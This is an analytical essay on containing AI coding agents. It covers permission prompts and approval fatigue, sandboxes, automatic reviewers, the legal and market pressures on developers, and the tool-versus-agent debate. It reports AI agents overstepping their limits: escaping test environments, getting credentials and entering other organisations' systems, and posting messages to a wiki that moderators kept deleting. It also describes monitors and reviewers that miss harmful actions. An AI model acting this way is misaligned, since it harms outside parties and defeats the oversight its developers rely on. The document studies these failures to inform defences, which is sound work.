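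The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on real projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Still, the testers missed six dangerous commands in seven, so programmers would have to be far more careful than they were for the check to be reliable.

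Users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Plans contain more to disagree with, which must explain part of the difference, but people may also look more carefully when they are asked a few questions they can easily judge.

Anthropic found that experienced users approved an agent's actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which the top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will remain effective, because agents are writing more complicated commands and users are starting to run several agents at once.

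### Full access and broad rules

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an enforced boundary as well as permission prompts. By default, it can change files only in the project folder and cannot use the network. It needs permission for anything else, so it often stops for approval of an ordinary download or a short script. Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, write that these interruptions frustrate users and often make long unattended jobs impossible.

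Some users respond by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox along with the prompts. Others write rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", although a Python program can do almost anything its user can. One settings file permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

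Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were as broad as the Python rule at OpenAI. About 62% of users had tried the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

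Similarly, few applications used Java's Security Manager, and most of those that did granted every permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the appeal of bypassing an agent's checks to upkeep. A sandbox needs new settings whenever the agent has to do something new, while bypassing the checks takes no work.

The figure for bypass mode probably overstates how many people have stopped restricting their agents. Anthropic's manual page *Choose a permission mode* recommends that mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, which still restricts the agent when the permission prompts are off. It is unclear how many of the sessions ran inside one.

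Restrictions on agents seem to be even more neglected in public code. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 10,008 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 6,145 files that configure coding agents. Only 31 of these (0.5%) declared what the agent was allowed to do, whereas 33% of files that configure GitHub's own automated jobs declared permissions.

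This comparison is very weak evidence of how many people restrict their agents. GitHub's jobs have a standard way to declare permissions, but coding agents do not, so Madatha's software could easily have missed some declarations. Of the 37 apparent matches it found, 6 were wrong. Many agent files contain plain-English instructions, and a developer would have little reason to put enforceable limits in them. Claude Code also reads permissions from each user's private settings and from an employer's central settings, which the survey could not see. Madatha, who designed a system for managing these files, calls the result only "indicative".

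The survey provides somewhat better evidence about maintenance. About 58% of the agent files had not changed since someone first added them, though half were no more than about four months old. If developers seldom revise an agent's general instructions, they would probably also let a detailed list of permissions go out of date.

### What people allow with their personal data

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied a broader group than programmers. They recruited 205 American adults online and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share to complete tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. Participants could allow or refuse sharing, either once or permanently. Five questions included data that the task did not need. Every question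 came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

No participant chose correctly for every piece of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the pieces. Participants overshared far more often than they withheld something necessary. They let the assistant share unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly identified it as unnecessary.

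They were more careful with sensitive information. When a task needed a social security number, they refused to share it in about 46% of cases. They gave permanent permission for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance.

The researchers decided what each task needed, so they counted a deliberate refusal to share a passport number as a mistake. The assistant was imaginary, which may have made people less cautious. But participants overshared even though the researchers had first asked them about privacy to put them on their guard.

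Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on the predictions it was most confident about. This could save users a lot of prompts, but the system learns what people would allow, which is often more than the task requires, so it could automate their oversharing.

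### Letting a program decide

With OpenAI's automatic reviewer, released in April 2026, Codex still works in its sandbox, but when it needs to do something outside, a separate agent reviews the request in place of the user. That agent tries to judge whether the action is safe and whether the user wanted it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the drop in interruptions with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under the manual system. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, though they put the general figure at roughly 200. By the end of April, this mode accounted for most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop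 app.

Claude Code's equivalent is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as an optional research preview, and auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that about 7% of conversations in a similar mode are interrupted at least once.

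An automatic reviewer monitors an agent rather than containing it, so it can miss harmful actions. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the testers did. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

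Automatic approval loosens control for users who previously read every request carefully, but tightens it for those who had approved all Python commands in advance, because auto mode ignores rules that broad. The second group seems to be far larger.

Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

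### Sandboxes that permit unattended work

A sandbox can also reduce interruptions, because an agent does not need to ask about actions that stay inside the boundary. Anthropic added one to Claude Code that uses the operating system to confine the agent's changes to the project folder and block the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's agent stops 40% less often with a sandbox. When they wrote, about a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox. Neither the 84% nor the 40% figure measures how much work the agents finished.

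Cursor had to compromise to make its sandbox practical. Its engineers rejected virtual machines, which started too slowly and used too much memory, and Apple's App Sandbox, which would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. On the Mac, they settled on an older Apple mechanism that Chrome also uses. At first, agents kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked, but they recovered much more easily after the engineers changed the error messages to show which limit was responsible.

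Cursor's forum post *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox over an extremely detailed list of permitted commands. Phone makers made a similar choice when they put one boundary around each app. The limits became less precise, but users had less to set up.

Companies now sell sandboxes as a way to get more work out of agents. Docker (2026), which makes container software, advertises one for running agents in "YOLO mode", slang for letting them act without asking. According to the Docker manual, Cursor's agent runs commands in this sandbox without approval prompts by default. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container so that Claude Code can work unattended.

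Microsoft engineers came to a similar view after running an agent that looks after cloud services for a year. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), they argue that someone who approves every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". They would reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, and make the environment safe enough for the agent to do much more of its other work alone.

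All these companies have something to sell, but their customers' motive is plausible, because even a customer who cares only about productivity has a reason to use a sandbox that lets an agent run overnight. The restricted systems that won earlier markets also gave customers something they wanted besides security.

### How Claude Cowork's boundary changed

Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for office workers, most of whom cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so it relied on isolating the agent instead of asking them to approve commands. In the first version, everything ran inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. The agent could access the folder its user had chosen and a settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. No program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by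 contrast, a program outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it, so a tired user can approve a command that runs outside it.

The stricter design made Cowork less reliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach.

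Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, programs on the user's computer that give an agent extra tools, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some also needed to work with databases or other software on the user's computer. The move gave up more protection than moving the agent loop, because the virtual machine no longer confines these programs at all. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves a company's administrators to decide which ones to allow.

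Isolation caused another problem for corporate customers, who often run software on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity. That software could show that a virtual machine was running but not what Claude was doing inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. These customers objected to the isolation for security reasons, because it interfered with monitoring they already relied on.

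Cowork lost some of its containment because customers needed it to start reliably and work with their existing software and security tools. Many earlier secure systems had similar trouble with compatibility. But Cowork kept its virtual machine, and code the agent runs still cannot leave it.

### Public reports of damaged files

Company statistics cover little of what happens when restrictions fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of software flaws. The reports described confirmed harm in 158 cases, demonstrated an attack in 49 and identified a weakness in 83. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, used an agent to classify the full set, and then checked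 its work.

In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, some of which may be among the 80, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show what the script will do to the user's files.

Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate jobs, such as running a project's tests, and others left valuable files exposed. When a command is blocked, some products offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

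The reports are better evidence of how restrictions fail than of how risky agents are. They cannot show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and people are more likely to publicise a disaster. They also cannot show that automatic approval is more dangerous than manual approval without a count of the people using each.

Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most permission prompts with a way to undo changes. In their system, YoloFS, the agent can change files without asking, but the changes stay in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can go back to an earlier version. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. The prompt names the file instead of the command, so one answer covers every command that might open it.

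The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three, but a user could still have rejected them. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. Interruptions fell from 0.9 per task without YoloFS to 0.4 with it, the same average as Codex with its ordinary sandbox.

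The main benefit of YoloFS is that mistakes can be undone, since a conventional sandbox reduced interruptions just as much. The tests with hidden damage used projects of only 10 to 41 lines, and no real user reviewed the final changes. After a long job, someone facing hundreds of changes might accept them as carelessly as people now approve commands. YoloFS also cannot take back an email or undo a change to an online database.

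### Three outcomes and the current defaults

When people tire of a restriction, they may abandon it, as they do when they give an agent full access to their computer. A company may instead automate the restriction by having a program approve actions in place of a person. Or the company may make the restriction coarser but mandatory, so that the agent acts freely within a boundary its user cannot remove.

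Product defaults show how far each of these has gone. The table draws on Anthropic's manual from September 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June, and Cursor's *Run Modes* from November.

| Product | Boundary at the default setting | Who reviews riskier actions | Can the user remove the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individual and team plans | None, but a sandbox is available | A model | Yes |
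| Claude Code, enterprise plans | None, but a sandbox is available | The user | Yes |
| Codex on the user's computer | Changes only in the project folder; no network | The user | Yes |
| Cursor on the user's computer | A sandbox for terminal commands where possible | A model | Yes |
| Cursor's cloud agents | A separate computer | Nobody | No |

Vendors are moving away from asking a person to approve each action. In May 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode, though leaving the list of approved commands empty has the same effect. A week later, it made automatic review the recommended default. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on individual and team plans, and promised to notify enterprise administrators before changing the default on their plans.

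Enforced boundaries are becoming more common but are far from universal. When Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents in early 2026, two had a sandbox turned on by default, three offered one as an option and one had none. The code editor Zed now also sandboxes its agent's commands and web requests by default. The boundaries vary in strength, too. Cursor's default setting lets the agent read files outside the project, although in October 2026 the company added an option to require permission for this.

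Boundaries that users cannot remove exist mainly where the vendor controls the computer or, as with Cowork, supplies a virtual machine. Codex's cloud version, for example, runs in OpenAI's containers. Users can turn on internet access there, but they cannot give the agent access to their own machines. These products are the closest to the phone sandboxes that succeeded in their market.

Employers could make boundaries mandatory on programmers' computers too. Cursor lets a company's administrators decide which modes its staff can use, and some of its corporate customers were blocking roughly 40% of agents' actions before they adopted automatic review. A programmer who turns off approval prompts saves time, but the employer bears much of the loss if the agent deletes a database. The employer also loses output while an agent waits for approval, so it has a reason to prefer a boundary that lets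 the agent keep working.

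## How accidents, buyers and laws shift the cost of harm

When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the stranger bears the loss unless publicity, a customer or a law shifts it to a company that could have prevented the break-in. Microsoft faced a similar situation in 2002, after attacks on its products had caused damage around the world.

### Microsoft's memo of 2002

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". Security would now take precedence over features, as Cherry reported in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002).

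Accounts of the motive differ. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the memo to a series of attacks that included Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", malicious programs that spread between computers running Microsoft software. CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002) reported that a company spokesman denied the memo was a response to any particular attack. Fisher (2002), in *Gates: Security Over Features*, linked the memo to the coming launch of .NET, Microsoft's new framework for building software, and to the company's poor reputation for security. These explanations are compatible, since the attacks had damaged a reputation that Microsoft needed for .NET.

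Microsoft arranged for 7,000 programmers to stop development in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. It later set out security steps for its product teams in the Security Development Lifecycle (Microsoft, 2022). The training effort was the company's third security initiative in a year, which gave reason to doubt it would last, but Cherry thought its chances were better because it came from the company's leaders. The Register also complained that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation before it made one simple change to its email program. But ten years later, security experts inside and outside the company told Silicon UK that Windows had become much harder to compromise.

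Microsoft acted on security in 2002, after Windows had dominated personal computers for years. That fits Anderson and Moore's prediction that a vendor adds security after it has won its market. The attacks explain why Microsoft acted then and not in 1998, which its dominance does not. Microsoft also wanted customers to trust it in the newer market for .NET, which it did not yet dominate, so security was partly a way of competing.

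No liability law forced the change. The victims mostly paid for their own repairs, while Microsoft's reputation suffered. Microsoft chose a remedy that required little work from outside developers. It trained its programmers to write fewer bugs, but left ordinary Windows programs with their ambient authority.

### Who paid for the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated environment during tests of their hacking abilities and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during similar tests.

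Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and work out what the agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had obtained working credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they could not tell a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to review more than 17,000 actions. It then asked OpenAI for $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Payment would move the loss to the company that could have prevented it, but the demand was not a lawsuit.

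OpenAI bore some of the loss itself. The agents had also entered its internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Its investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI may have taken that time from its existing research budget, in which case the investigation displaced other research. Forlini adds that OpenAI was preparing to go public and that its handling of the incident could affect the share price.

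The organisations whose systems Claude entered might never have sought compensation from anyone. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real business data. Anthropic found the incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. A company that checked a random 1% of those runs would have had only about a 6% chance of finding any of the six.

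Some harm may never cost the developer anything. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents that filled pages of a German wiki with messages to each other while moderators tried to delete them. Researchers inferred that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down, apparently without disclosing the episode.

The tests also show which dangers the two companies had guarded against. OpenAI had automatic reviewers and other safeguards on the products it sold, and it monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it had not applied these protections to the tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It improved its monitors with hindsight, so the estimate may be generous. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards on its released models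 would have blocked what Claude did.

Both companies had deliberately left off safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. This is a good reason to allow hacking inside the test, but it does not explain why nobody was watching for traffic that left it. The lack of monitoring partly fits the economic prediction that firms protect their own property and customers before they protect strangers, although OpenAI's own systems were exposed too.

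### What the developers changed

In its first statement, in July, OpenAI announced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and it gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work (OpenAI, 2026). It locked away the unreleased model that had been mainly responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. At the end of August its largest planned such run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

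OpenAI is also building more isolated sandboxes and has added controls so that one compromised job cannot reach the internet by itself. It now requires a program to monitor the written reasoning of any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

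Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs. Under the rules in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), such tests now run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access apart from the connection to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. A classifier blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, the hacking tests and most of that training had resumed.

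The companies report delays to training more clearly than delays to release. In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why, only weeks after the incident, it had released Astra, a model the company acknowledged would be harder to monitor.

These changes mostly affect the companies' own researchers and contractors. Anthropic says its rules for testers do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Sealing a test environment creates no work for outside developers, so these changes are weak evidence of how far either company would restrict the agents it sells.

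### Laws that charge for harm and laws that require disclosure

Hacking is a crime when a person does it, but Forlini reports that the law is unclear on whether an agent counts as an extension of its developer. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), the attorneys general of 15 states write that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They ask the company to keep its records and to stop the kind of test that led to the breach until it can show that it can run such tests safely. A long pause would also be risky, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

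Newer laws deal with software or AI more directly, but they differ in what they make a developer pay for.

| Law | When it applies | Does it reach agents? | What the developer faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes, because software counts as a product | Compensation to people harmed by a defect |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from September 2026; security requirements from December 2027 | Programs installed on a device; less clearly, services used only online | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
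| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Through the model; its reach over tests is in dispute | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Through the model | Penalties for breaking or misstating its own safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Through the model | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines |
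| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Through the model | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Only the Product Liability Directive compensates the victim. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A consumer whose agent permanently destroyed family photographs could claim for the lost data. Hugging Face could not, because the directive compensates only individuals. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, which includes most of the data coding agents work on. Courts have not yet decided whether an agent without a sandbox is defective.

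The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring containment. Manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and limit the ways an attacker can get in. From December 2027, a regulator could reasonably ask why a coding agent ships with its sandbox turned off, as Claude Code did in September 2026. Any fine would depend on the breach and the size of the company, and would not reimburse anyone.

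The American state laws mainly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own safety plan, may change it as needed, and breaks the law by violating it or lying about it, according to an account quoted by Fortune (2026). A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of doing so with an earlier coding model. A developer can make violations less likely by committing to less in its plan. SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that only exposes data might not qualify unless it met another part of the definition.

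Disclosure can still ease the lemons problem, and an independent audit would help more. Neither removes the externality, because a developer can accurately report that its agent harmed a stranger without owing the stranger compensation.

### The European dispute over testing

The AI Act may produce the first large fine for weak containment. It requires developers of the most powerful models to identify and reduce risks to society at large (Euronews, 2026). In October the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic of the Commission's first requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

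In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A hypothetical company with yearly sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 40 times the highest estimate for OpenAI's investigation.

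The Act may not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both views from Euronews and reports that the Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

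Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of an exemption for testing, but it would leave a large gap, because the law would cover agents on sale and exempt the places where models run with the fewest safeguards. The official's reading would hold developers responsible for escapes that do damage in Europe. This resembles liability for harm, but a poorly contained test would go unpunished as long as nothing got out. An investigation could settle which reading is right, even without a fine. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argued before the incidents that the exemption had limits.

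### Insurers and large buyers

Insurers could put a price on containment without waiting for a court. An insurer that covered damage by agents would have to pay for their accidents, so it would have reason to charge less for a sandboxed agent, as it might for a building with sprinklers. There is little public evidence of such discounts. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, instead introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under an exclusion, the insured company pays for its own accidents, which gives it a reason to contain its agents but no guidance on which boundaries work. A stranger harmed by an agent may also find it harder to collect from a company without coverage.

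Large buyers can also make containment a condition of doing business. American agencies required C2 operating systems under the Orange Book, and vendors responded. The clearest example from 2026 is Anthropic's treatment of its outside testers. The three incidents had happened in an environment run by a contractor, Irregular, where a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new rules on isolation and monitoring, and resumed outside testing under those rules. Anthropic can insist on them because testers need access to its models.

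Companies that buy finished agents have less uniform demands, though some limit which modes their programmers can use. A hospital or bank would reward vendors more for containment if it required proof of an agent's boundary before buying. It would be paying mainly for its own safety, but a boundary that blocks unapproved network connections also protects people outside the organization.

### Changes that may last

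The pauses were temporary, and many had ended by September. Staff return to their usual work, and a company that has sold its shares no longer has to worry about the opening price. Rebuilt sandboxes are more likely to survive because most of the expense comes at the start. Rules for contractors may also last if somebody keeps checking them. Laws with fixed dates do not depend on public attention, although governments can move the dates. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

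OpenAI's response to early warnings shows how easily a company can carry on after a warning that nobody outside knows about. A team there saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. Representative Casar's office lists further alerts on 27 June and 5 July and objects that evaluations continued each time. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system after the July alert, but it restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. It made much larger changes after the breach reached another company and became public, which suggests that outside harm and publicity mattered, although the breach was also far more serious than the warnings.

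Comparing the companies before and after July cannot establish how much the incidents changed their incentives. Anthropic had already begun a company-wide security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new features. OpenAI attributes its new safeguards partly to the abilities of Astra, which was coming anyway. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The leading developers all learned of the incidents at about the same time, so there is no similar but unaware company to compare them with.

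Counts of later incidents would also be hard to interpret. Better monitoring can raise the number of incidents a company finds while the true number falls, and a company that fears lawsuits may look less carefully or publish less. The companies' spending and delays are better evidence that they took the problem seriously, but both companies reported these themselves, and neither has given a total. It would be a stronger sign of changed incentives if a developer kept its tests sealed even when that delayed a model its rivals were about to match.

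## Whether the history predicts the fate of agent containment

The prediction that contained agents will lose in the market assumes that the pressures which defeated earlier secure designs also act on agent containment, and that nothing new offsets them. These assumptions hold better for some kinds of containment than for others, because a container on a vendor's server faces different pressures from a permission that expires after one payment. Market success would not show that containment works, because customers could buy millions of sandboxes and still suffer attacks that sandboxes do not stop.

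### Why autonomy sells

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that buyers will keep choosing systems that act on their own. A tool AI gives people answers and leaves the action to them. Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the idea in 2011, used Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent AI would drive the car.

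Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. In a hypothetical example, a job takes an agent 10 minutes of work and 10 minutes of waiting for someone's approval. A model that works ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and removing the approval step as well cuts it to 1. Waiting took up half the time with the old model and takes up 91% with the new one, so as models get faster, removing human approval saves a larger share of the time.

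People may also come to contribute little. In "advanced chess", where players compete with a computer's help, people at first chose most of the moves and later picked among moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, including misclicks.

This is a strong argument against approving every action, but a much weaker one against containment. An agent in a sandbox has to wait for approval only when it needs something outside. A company can remove the 10 minutes of waiting either by sandboxing the agent or by dropping all limits, and Amdahl's law gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

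Gwern's other argument does count against boundaries. Agents may reason better than tools because they can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult outside software or the internet. A sandbox without a network connection takes away some of those choices. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer. By the same logic, an unrestricted agent can always match a contained one. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which a buyer will doubt if their agent has just deleted a database.

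Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The forecast that companies would build agents has come true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book warning about superintelligent AI, says companies build them because doing so makes business sense and users want them. This doesn't show how much authority buyers will insist on giving those agents.

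### Proposals for AI that does not act

Some researchers would restrict the kind of system that companies build, instead of limiting a general agent. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, proposed "comprehensive AI services". Many specialised systems would each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some would help develop others. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

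Drexler does not claim that nobody will build agents. The online discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his statement that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". It warns that people could easily use the methods behind well-behaved tools to build badly behaved agents, but notes that nearly every approach carries this danger.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research. It could also screen an agent's proposed actions by estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking those with too high a risk.

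Drexler's services apply least privilege to the design of the AI itself. A translation service, for example, doesn't need access to anyone's email. The difficulty comes when a customer wants a whole job done, because someone or something has to choose the services, call them in order and pass the results along. If a language model does that, it is an agent under the definition used here, whatever its components are.

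Bengio's guard has better commercial prospects because a company could sell it alongside agents. It would then be a form of monitoring, with the advantage that the guard has no goals that an attacker or a training error could redirect.

Supporters of tools can also answer Gwern's claim about intelligence. A tool need not be much less intelligent than an agent, because language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action. But a tool that capable is also easy to turn into an agent. Developers began connecting language models to command lines in 2020, within weeks of getting access to a capable one. A company that sells only a tool therefore leaves it to customers or rivals to turn the tool into an agent.

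### The authority that agents inherit

Most agents start work in systems that give permissions to people, not to tasks. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent whose permissions limited which part of a gym's booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI says a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, but other rules have to control what the agent may do there. It wants every permission to name a person, an action, a resource and a condition, and authority only to narrow as one agent delegates to another.

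A booking service that has no such permissions needs new software, which the agent's owner cannot write. The porting work therefore shifts from the program inside the boundary, which can stay as it is, to the services outside it.

Anthropic reached a similar view after the attack in which Claude Cowork uploaded files to a stranger's account. Its engineers had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. They now suggest treating each entry as granting a capability, because it permits every function at that address.

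Some developers hope that such limits will become unnecessary. Trębacz and colleagues write that the industry should aim for agents "trusted to have the same level of permissions as employees", and they suggest in a footnote that such agents could arrive as soon as late 2026. If they are right, containment may be needed for only a few years.

Employers restrict even people they trust, because honest people make mistakes and criminals deceive them. A bank clerk, for example, cannot approve their own loan. Giving an agent an employee's account would be riskier than letting the employee use it, because the account gives access to everything the job requires, while the agent may be doing only one task. A trick that works on one copy of a model will also probably work on thousands.

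Anthropic said that the losses from not deploying agents favour adoption, provided someone can make the products safe. It has sometimes acted on that condition, judging in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to ship. Restricting an agent can also enlarge its market. Anthropic notes that customers can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change the data.

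### Boundaries that need no rewriting

The restricted systems that clearly won either had no old software to preserve or ran it almost unchanged. Agent sandboxes can also run existing software almost unchanged. Willison (2026), who favours hard boundaries, argues that people should assume an agent's commands might do anything the underlying process is allowed to do, so deterministic software outside the agent should set the limits. Willison was writing about an agent from the data company Snowflake that could run certain listed commands without approval. An attacker had hidden a harmful command inside one that looked safe.

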